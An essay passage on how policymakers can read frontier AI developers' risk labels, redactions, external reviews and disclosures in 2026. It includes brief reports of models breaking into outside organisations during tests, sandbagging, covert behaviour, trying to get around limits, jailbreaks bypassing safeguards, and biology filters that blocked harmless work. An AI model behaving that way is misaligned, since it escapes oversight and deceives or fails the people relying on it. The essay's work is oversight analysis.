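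US federal arrangements are voluntary or informal. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. NDTV Profit quoted Trump calling it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The accord could bring in outside auditors before Illinois does. However, hiring an auditor doesn't make the findings public, and officials can't penalise a company for dropping a voluntary promise.

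The administration has also made less formal demands. In June 2026 an official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Anthropic's Mythos would need to go through the administration (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A rival's product is a poor threshold, because a company whose model is better than Mythos at finding security flaws but worse at exploiting them would have to guess whether the demand applied. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

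### What developers can leave out

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of the evidence. A company that named the step in making a pathogen where its model helps most would be telling attackers where to use the model. A full description of a classifier would help people get around it. Publishing test questions lets later models learn the answers. Companies also want to hide their training methods from rivals and their security measures from thieves.

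But outsiders often need the withheld information to judge whether a verdict such as "low" is right. If the argument for "low" is that the classifier works, checking it requires knowing how the classifier works and what it misses. Trade secrecy deserves more suspicion than the other reasons for withholding information because the company benefits from it directly, and a page that describes a valuable method may also contain an embarrassing result.

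SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The attorney general could therefore compare the two versions later, but would first need a reason to do so.

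### Anthropic's redactions and outside reviews

Anthropic has published more detailed redaction rules than the law requires, and it has changed them as it gained experience. In its pilot sabotage report of October 2025, Anthropic (2025) said it removed text either because the text would make misuse more likely or because it would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify doing so. Anthropic gave much the same reasons in a later report under its 2026 policy.

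The policy itself, in the version Anthropic adopted in July 2026, is looser. It has a longer, explicitly incomplete list of reasons for redaction, and its allowance for protecting trade secrets doesn't mention the public benefit. Anthropic says it will aim to minimise redactions, but the explicit test of whether the company's interests outweigh the public's appears only in the instructions for outside reviewers, so it applies only when there is a review.

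The public can see that text is missing but often can't tell how important it is. Anthropic redacted even the title of one appendix in the contents list of its February 2026 Risk Report. METR read a version of that report with five passages missing from the public version. In August, Anthropic redacted an incident from its next report. The Next Web listed that incident among three things that would settle its doubts about the report.

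Anthropic expects its own employees to act as a check, reasoning that many of them will see the full report and can object if the public version is misleading. Until July 2026, it had to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Now the unredacted report must go to at least 200 employees, and the rest of that group gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The change is a reasonable security measure, but it means fewer people can notice a misleading redaction.

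Outside reviewers could provide a stronger check. Anthropic must arrange a full external review when a Risk Report meets both of these conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report fits this description.

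The Trust can also ask for a review when these conditions are not met, a power that Anthropic gave it in April 2026.

Anthropic could withhold from reviewers only what the law prevents it from sharing or what it needs to keep confidential to preserve its legal rights. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

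Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, then asks for public comments within 30 days. The company's executives will already have approved the report by then. Anthropic wants reviews to finish before the board and the Trust consider a report, but does not yet require this.

No review had been compulsory by August 2026. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, so by its own account it had not reached the research threshold. The Trust had not asked for a review either. thezvi wrote that in the Trust's place he would at least ask for one next time.

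Anthropic also made the condition harder to meet in July 2026, when it revised the research threshold again. Progress in AI now has to be twice as fast as two different rates: the one the company would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has seen over an extended period without such help. (A model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost would also cross the threshold.)

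Suppose a measure of AI capability once rose by 10 points a year. Easy ideas then run out, and human researchers alone would manage only 5 points a year, but AI tools keep the pace at 10. AI has doubled the rate of progress that people could achieve alone. But the threshold now requires 20 points a year, twice the earlier rate, so Anthropic would not have to arrange a review, however much of its report it redacted.

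Anthropic says the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady pace of progress doesn't suggest this has begun. That is a fair argument about when the danger becomes extreme, but a weaker one about when outsiders should be able to check the company's reasoning, because a company that already depends on AI for half its progress has plenty for them to examine.

Some outside reviews have taken place voluntarily. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts, and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, based on an unredacted copy. METR examined the 11 February version and then a revision it received on 3 March,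 and it expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision.

METR's third review, in May 2026, covered the February Risk Report's section on automated research. METR read the redacted passages and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It again expected Anthropic to change the public version, and promised a further review if the changes affected its opinion. During these reviews, Anthropic could correct its report while METR was still examining it. METR reviewed only one section of the February report, so it did not assess the verdicts on biological weapons.

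### What Google DeepMind promises to tell governments

Google DeepMind keeps more discretion over what it tells governments. Under its September 2025 framework, the company aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if it judges that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It aims to do so only where sharing would help make AI safer. The information may include evaluation results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality.

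Google DeepMind makes all of these judgements itself. If a model reaches the level for cyberattacks but the company believes its safeguards are good enough, the risk no longer counts as "unmitigated". Under the framework, the company does not then promise to tell any government, although officials might want to check those safeguards. It also makes no such promise for a model that has reached only the alert threshold. OpenAI, by contrast, told the US administration about its planned delay of Astra while it was still unsure whether the model was Critical.

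Google's legal duties reduce the practical effect of this wording. Google signed the EU's Code, so it must give the AI Office a Model Report for each model the Code covers, whatever its own framework says. Google's discretion matters most in countries without such a rule.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic makes a broader promise to give selected US government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. It also promises to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. These commitments apply even if Anthropic has not concluded that the danger is unmitigated, though the company still decides what counts as "materially" and "significant".

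### What outside testers can verify

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can test a model themselves instead of relying on reports about it. If they get it to carry out an attack, the developer can't plausibly claim that the model lacks the ability. Government testers can also test for dangers that would be unsafe to describe in public.

Both institutes depend on the companies for access, however. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and it may receive a version that customers never use. Neither can tell from testing a model whether the company later ran its safeguards on every product. For example, testing the public version of Claude would not have revealed that Anthropic's contractor conversations went without classifiers for eleven months.

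CAISI's work on Claude Fable 5 shows how little of a test may reach the public. In June 2026, while the US government was restricting access to the model, CAISI tested its cybersecurity safeguards before and after Anthropic added a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Policymakers got that phrase from a company that was trying to get its product back on the market, and it is no more precise than "very low". Anthropic also reported that the new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts with one technique, which is a clearer result but does not cover other techniques.

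METR's reviews serve a different purpose from tests. A reviewer who has read the unredacted report can judge whether the argument supports the verdict and whether the redactions hide anything important. But METR can't easily discover facts that nobody at the company knows, such as a gap in monitoring, and it has to trust many of the answers it receives.

Outsiders need to know how much access a tester had before they can interpret "independently tested". Charnock and colleagues, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), proposed three levels:

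| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: testers send requests and read the answers | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box: testers also see or control some of the model's inner workings | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box: testers can examine the model's internals fully | Comprehensive |

If a model answers none of a tester's questions about making a toxin, a tester with AL1 access may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, is refusing or is deliberately underperforming. With AL2 access, the tester might see the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and find that the correct answer was nearly as likely as the refusal. With AL3 access, the tester could retrain the model to stop refusing, or search its internal activity for signs that it recognised the question. Even with AL3 access, the tester can't prove that an ability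 is absent, because researchers don't fully understand what they see inside a model.

Charnock and colleagues argue that more access reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability and gives others more reason to trust the result. But it also creates more opportunities for leaks and takes more of the company's time. They think companies could manage much of this with technical measures and with safeguards that other industries already use. They also treat the length of access separately from its level. A team with full access for three days may learn less than one with ordinary access for two months, so a developer should report both.

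The EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't fully define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels correspond to the different standards of access in the Code. If the AI Office adopted similar levels, a company could no longer satisfy the Code by reporting only that outsiders had tested its model.

### Grades for the companies

Other outsiders grade what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, December 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible.

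The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could raise its score to 52% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, defined the capabilities at which they would pause development, or looked systematically for unknown risks.

Anyone can check a published framework's score against its text, but the score doesn't show whether the company does what it promised. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or score badly despite taking precautions that its framework doesn't mention. Scores also depend on the choice of criteria. If the criteria include numerical risk limits, a company loses marks for rejecting them, even if it considered them and concluded that the numbers would be guesses.

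The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades the companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and disclosure. The experts used public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and the other five (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) got D or D−.

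Like risk labels, these letter grades can obscure how much companies differ. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same grade, although their underlying scores of 2.67 and 2.31 were 0.36 apart. Google DeepMind received a different grade from OpenAI with a score of 2.08, which was only 0.23 lower.

The experts behind the index consider published test results and the companies' safety records as well as their promises. But they can't inspect models or private documents, and the survey answers come from the companies themselves. They can criticise a developer for an alarming result it publishes, while a rival that never ran the test may lose marks only for not reporting one. The December 2025 grades also predate Anthropic's policy rewrite and the 2026 break-ins, so they don't cover how either leading company handled those events.

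### When a government acts on what a developer reports

The US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic had to switch the model off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Axios traces the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The suspension was not a response to a warning from Anthropic, whose published risk statements play no part in the decision in any of these accounts.

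The dispute exposed a gap in how companies and officials communicate. Anthropic thought the bypass was minor, but a person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was not taking it seriously enough. Anthropic then proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity, which would score how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of task the method works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. With such a scale, the two sides could have seen which of these points they disagreed about.

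A clearer case of officials acting on a disclosure came later that summer, when members of Congress wrote to Anthropic after it revealed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. In the letter, posted on Rep. Casar's website, they asked when the models had got in, how long they had operated outside their intended environment, and what data they had accessed or kept. They also asked whether Anthropic had found out about the break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its own records.

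Anthropic answered Casar and his colleagues but withheld some of what they had asked for, including logs. In a second letter, the members held Anthropic to the standard of OpenAI, which had published a full technical report on its own incident on 26 August, quarantined the model involved and held back its largest planned training run. They asked whether Anthropic would hold comparable work until METR had finished an independent review. They also asked it to commit to a report of similar depth, with a complete timeline and METR's full findings, and to give a date.

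The disclosures made these questions possible, and OpenAI's report made it harder for Anthropic to argue that so much detail was impractical. But a letter from individual members of Congress can't compel a company to hand anything over. Anthropic may also have had no duty to report the break-ins to California, because break-ins that injured nobody would probably not meet the state's definition of a critical safety incident. That definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has already caused harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

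## What an outsider can infer from a label

A legislator who reads that a model is rated "High", or that it fell below a threshold, usually can't see the model, the test logs or the arguments among the staff. The label is still evidence about whether the model has a dangerous ability. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the developer would have given the same label if it were wrong.

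### Updating on a label

Bayes' rule expresses that idea in numbers. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 200 have a dangerous ability and 800 do not. A reader who knows nothing else about a model in the group should put the chance that it has the ability at 20%. The developer's tests detect the ability in 80% of the models that have it and raise a false alarm for 10% of the models that lack it.

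| Developer's report | Models with the ability | Models without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Threshold reached" | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| "Below threshold" | 40 | 720 | 760 |

Of the 760 models reported as "below threshold", 40 have the ability, so that report lowers the chance from 20% to about 5%. "Threshold reached" raises it to 67% (160 of 240). The general formula for the first case is:

P(ability | "below") = P("below" | ability) × P(ability) / P("below") = 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.76 ≈ 0.05

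If the testers instead use poor prompts and small budgets, and catch only 40% of the models that have the ability, they will report 120 of those 200 models as "below threshold", along with the same 720 harmless ones. The chance that a model with this label has the ability is then 120 in 840, or about 14%, so the same label barely changes the estimate.

A developer that applies the label whenever it cannot rule out the ability will catch more of the models that have it, but will also raise more false alarms. If 200 of 1,000 models have the ability, and the developer labels 95% of those and 40% of the rest, it labels 190 models that have the ability and 320 that don't. A label therefore raises the chance that a model has the ability from 20% to only about 37%. Of the 490 unlabelled models, 10 have the ability, so the absence of a label lowers the chance to about 2%. This makes a precautionary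 label weak evidence of danger and its absence strong evidence of safety. Press coverage tends to get this backwards because only the presence of a label makes news.

If a developer gives every flagship model the same label, dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to have it. An outsider who thought a flagship model had a 20% chance of being dangerous before seeing the label should still think so afterward.

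How much an outside test adds depends on how independent it is of the first. If a second team works independently with equally good tests, 8 of the 656 models in which neither team finds the ability actually have it, or about 1%. If the second team uses the same prompts and tools and misses the same models, the chance that a model passing both tests has the ability stays close to 5%.

All of these inputs are illustrative. No developer publishes a catch rate or a false-alarm rate for its labels. The starting chance is the easiest input for a reader to estimate, because developers usually compare a new model with its predecessors. If the last model probably had the ability and the new one is stronger, a starting chance of 20% is far too low.

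The false-alarm rate is harder to estimate, but developers' thresholds give some indication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a virology test with images. Anthropic considers a score on this test notable if it matches the experts' average of 0.221. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, and two earlier models scored 0.55 and 0.59. All three scores are so far above the threshold that passing it doesn't help a reader tell the models apart.

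The catch rate, the chance that testing detects a dangerous ability the model has, is the hardest to estimate because measuring it directly would require models already known to have that ability. Readers have to judge it from the test conditions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran several biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version because refusals lowered the scores, and disclosed that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed. These details make a high catch rate more believable. If a developer doesn't provide them, a careful reader would assume a rate closer to 40% than 80%.

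### When a developer says nothing

Economists have a well-known argument for reading silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) consider a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it, but may keep quiet.

Suppose five developers have models with danger scores from 1 (safest) to 5, one each. If nobody publishes, readers assume each model has the average score, 3. The developers with scores of 1 and 2 look worse than they are, so they publish. Readers now know that the remaining three average 4, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. The last two average 4.5, so the developer with a 4 also publishes. Readers can then infer that the only silent developer has a 5, even though no law required anyone to publish.

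The argument holds only if readers know that the developer has the information. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) analyses what happens when they can't be sure. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a dangerous model, and only half of those 20 and half of the other 80 have run the relevant test. The 40 with good results publish them. The other 60 stay silent, 10 because they are hiding a bad result and 50 because they never tested. Ten of the untested developers also have a dangerous model, so the chance that a silent developer has one is 20 in 60, or 33%, compared with 20% for all developers. If everyone were known to have tested, that chance would be 100%.

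A developer has two reasons not to run a test that might go badly. Skipping the test avoids a result that would oblige the developer to act, and it gives other developers an innocent explanation for reporting nothing, which is that they may not have tested either. A legal duty to test removes that explanation, so it can make silence more informative even if officials never see the results.

Readers may also be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin ran a disclosure game in a laboratory. Players with bad numbers often withheld them, and the other players guessed that the hidden numbers were better than they were. A legislator with little time would probably make the same mistake.

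Developers sometimes have a good reason to withhold details, because a detailed biology result could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer leave such details out of its public report, show them to an independent body such as a government safety institute, and publish that body's statement. Readers would then know that someone without the developer's interests had looked at the withheld details.

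A missing result also deserves more suspicion if the developer could easily have produced it. An uplift trial with human volunteers takes months, so a developer may well not have had time for one. Rerunning an existing test with the safeguards off takes little work when the developer owns the model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that developers may report only results obtained with safeguards on. Leaving out the safeguards-off result is therefore more suspicious than leaving out the trial.

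### Exaggerating and understating

Critics accuse AI developers of exaggerating their models' danger for publicity and of understating it so they can release the models. Each practice would weaken a different part of the evidence. The table uses the first test again, with an 80% catch rate and 10% false alarms, and assumes the developer chooses at random which models to mislabel.

| What the developer does | Chance of the ability if labelled | Chance if not labelled |
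|---|---|---|
| Follows its tests | 67% | 5% |
| Also labels half the models its tests cleared, for publicity | 29% | 5% |
| Leaves the label off half the models its tests flagged, to release them sooner | 67% | 14% |

If a developer exaggerates risk, an alarming label is less informative, but the absence of one is as reassuring as before. Understating risk makes that absence less reassuring without making an alarming label less informative. A developer that explains away half of its alarming test results gives readers about as little reassurance as one with a weak test. Readers who suspect hype should therefore discount alarming labels, and those who suspect commercial pressure should discount reassuring ones, but neither suspicion is a reason to ignore labels altogether.

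In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of exaggerating risks and using fear to win regulation that would favour it. An older example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI declined to release in full in February 2019 because people might misuse it, then released in full that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, which suggests that most of the original blocks had stopped harmless work.

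These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because an honestly cautious developer would also issue a few warnings about harms that never occurred. Blocking paying biologists by mistake makes the product worse, so it would be an odd way to seek publicity.

Critics who accuse a developer of understating risk often dispute its reasons for placing a model below a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, placed that model below Mythos 5 in dangerous biology, so Anthropic gave it lighter biological safeguards than Fable 5. Anthropic cited the model's unproductive self-checking and habit of over-engineering tasks, but thezvi argued in *Claude Opus 5* that a smart user could correct both. He added that nobody would let the model sit idle for eight hours in a 24-hour study that cost $10,000. He also complained that models had outgrown Anthropic's tests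 of autonomy, leaving the company to rely on impressions.

Several corrections have shown that a developer's first assessment was too low. Anthropic had to raise its February assessment of the risk from known biological weapons after finding the gap in its classifiers, and OpenAI admitted that it had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. Neither case shows an intention to mislead, but a reader who relies on an honest underestimate will still judge the risk to be lower than it is.

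The 2026 record therefore gives somewhat more reason to doubt developers' reassurances than their warnings. It doesn't support a charge of deliberate concealment like those McCaslin and colleagues recall from other industries. In one of their examples, Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug was withdrawn. The same company could also exaggerate risk at one time and understate it at another. A developer loses little by forecasting that future models will be dangerous, so it has little reason to avoid exaggerating. A label on a finished model may delay its launch, which gives the developer a reason to understate the risk.

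### What follows from a label, and what doesn't

An outsider can firmly conclude from a label only that the developer judged this model against its own definition on this date. They can then look up what the framework requires and check whether the developer did it. Readers might also draw four other conclusions that a label doesn't support.

- **That one company's model is more dangerous than another's.** The companies define their labels differently, and Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks at all.
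- **That catastrophe has a particular probability.** A capability label leaves out the number of attackers and the strength of the safeguards. In July, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and still judged the catastrophic risk in that category to be low, though not negligible.
- **That the product on sale is safe, or unsafe.** Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos 5.1. A capability label can't distinguish them. Nor does it change when a company adjusts its filters after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.
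- **That the company has nothing stronger.** Developers use some models only internally.

Anthropic's Model 2 is an example of the last problem. It is more capable than Mythos 5, but outsiders can't easily tell by how much. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use the model heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. thezvi notes that it is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers. He suspects the index understates the model's capability because Anthropic built it for internal work and gave it fewer general skills.

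The August Risk Report covers Model 2, so a reader who wants to know about Anthropic's strongest systems has to read that report as well as the labels on the models the company sells.

### Reading the Claude Opus 5.5 statement

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The summary in the model's *System Card* (2026) is about as clear as these statements get, but a hurried reader would still infer more from several of its sentences than they support.

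On biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic writes that "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities", where CB-1 is the threshold for help with known weapons. The word "treat" is important. Three weeks earlier, in the summary of the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it judged the model to have CB-1 capabilities. It was less sure in the body of that card, where it wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing, and that its results support the view that Mythos 5.1 "may" pass.

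Those results were mixed. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a test of designing DNA that could evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, the model met all five criteria for only 1 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic has doubts about that test and plans to drop it.

Anthropic also carries the CB-1 label over from one model to the next. It applied the label to Opus 5 because that model was broadly more capable than earlier ones it had already treated as CB-1, such as Sonnet 4.6. The company says that once the safeguards are in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a reasonable use of its staff, but a reader who already knew Opus 5's label learns almost nothing from the same label on Opus 5.5.

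Anthropic also claims that Opus 5.5 does not have CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel weapons. Since May, the test for CB-2 has been whether a model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. thezvi thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries that it excludes others. For example, a state laboratory might already employ two of the world's leading specialists and use a model to finish in one year instead of four. The model would have replaced nobody, so it could stay below CB-2. It might well have met the threshold under the February wording, which was based on whether the model gave significant help to groups with expert support.

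Anthropic bases the verdict largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and did not improve on "several of the weaknesses" that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, though it may have improved on the others. The weaknesses Anthropic had listed for Mythos 5.1 were weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that take expertise to catch.

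The evidence behind that earlier verdict was more mixed than the word "not" suggests. Anthropic asked experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 helped them plan an attack. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, the rating for help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and another gave it a 0. The biologists' median rating was 2. No expert gave it a 4, the rating for help comparable to a world-leading expert's.

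In a separate exercise, five teams used AI models to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate and a specialist in using the models, and two of the teams included experts on plant disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the expert teams' plans from the others, and the best team of generalists beat one expert team on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, although the plant disease experts noticed a technical trade-off that the model had missed.

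This plan is relevant to CB-2 because the threshold describes replacing rare expertise, but it was a plan for defending crops, so it doesn't show that a team could build a weapon. Anthropic said in the earlier card that it held its judgement "with some uncertainty". The paragraph on biological risk in the Opus 5.5 summary omits that phrase, even though its judgement depends on the earlier one.

Anthropic states that it is deploying the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Opus 5 had the same pair of labels in July, CB-1 but not CB-2, and received only the protections used for the older Opus 4.8. An outsider could not have inferred this difference from the labels alone. "The same safeguards as Fable 5" is also ambiguous without a date, because Anthropic cut the blocks on that model in August.

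A filter that blocks 85% fewer requests may still stop every dangerous one. If it had been blocking 1,000 requests and only 10 were dangerous, Anthropic could let 850 harmless ones through and still stop all 10. Constantin reports that the safeguards continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology. To judge the loss of protection, an official would need to know how many dangerous requests the filter caught before and after the change, which can't be worked out from the total number of blocks.

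On AI research, Anthropic reports no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI, and says "external testing produced findings consistent with this determination". METR (2026) reports that it did its part of that testing under an unpaid agreement, using five tasks and 10 business days of access to the model through Anthropic's API. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

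METR looked only at whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, or whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not set out to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policy and did not assess the model's alignment. But Anthropic's next sentence is about alignment, so a reader could easily think the reassurance covers that too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) makes this misreading even easier, because it says only that external evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release.

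In the next sentence, Anthropic keeps the "low" rating for misalignment risk from its August Risk Report. That report covers events only up to 15 July, 69 days before the company released Opus 5.5. The limitations Anthropic lists there include the possibility that models are better at covert behaviour, and recognise tests more often, than it believes.

Comparing labels can also mislead. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk for Opus 5 as "very low" in July, and the rating rose to "low" in August because the company had become less certain of its assessment. Someone who compared the cards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would conclude that the newer model is more dangerous, although Anthropic's own tests suggest the opposite. Opus 5.5 has the best results so far on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, and Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026)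 reports that in one evaluation it tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5.

Readers can misunderstand which risk a label refers to, as well as how high that risk is. When Anthropic changed its rating from "very low" to "low" in August, SiliconANGLE wrote that the change concerned a category of "smaller hazards", but Anthropic was rating the risk of catastrophic harm.

The part of the summary on cyberattacks has no label, though it may deserve an official's attention most. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test Anthropic reports. Anthropic had limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, and three weeks later it put a model with similar skills on general sale. It relies on safeguards to compensate for the wider access, as it does with Fable 5.1. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Most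 customers will therefore rarely get the model described by the card's cyber scores for this kind of work, unless they find a way around the rerouting.

Anthropic calls its extra margin against such attempts temporary and plans to reduce false alarms. It also says it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", but how reassuring that is depends on how thorough and competent the search was. In a separate test without the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. That result appears in the same summary as the labels, but no label or verdict reflects it.

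An official who had read the summary this way could put these questions to Anthropic:

1. What result would lead you to remove the CB-1 label, and when did you last run a test that could have produced it?
2. On which of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 did Opus 5.5 improve, and would it cross the February version of that threshold?
3. Which of the biology results come from Opus 5.5 itself, from which version, and with which safeguards on?
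4. What share of dangerous biology requests did the filters stop before the August change, and what share do they stop now?
5. What did each outside tester examine, for how long, and what did you change in its summary?
6. How would you rate the misalignment risk from Opus 5.5 alone, and have you started using any model more capable than Model 2 since 15 July?
7. How often do attackers get past the cyber rerouting when they can keep trying, and will you announce it when you narrow the temporary margin?
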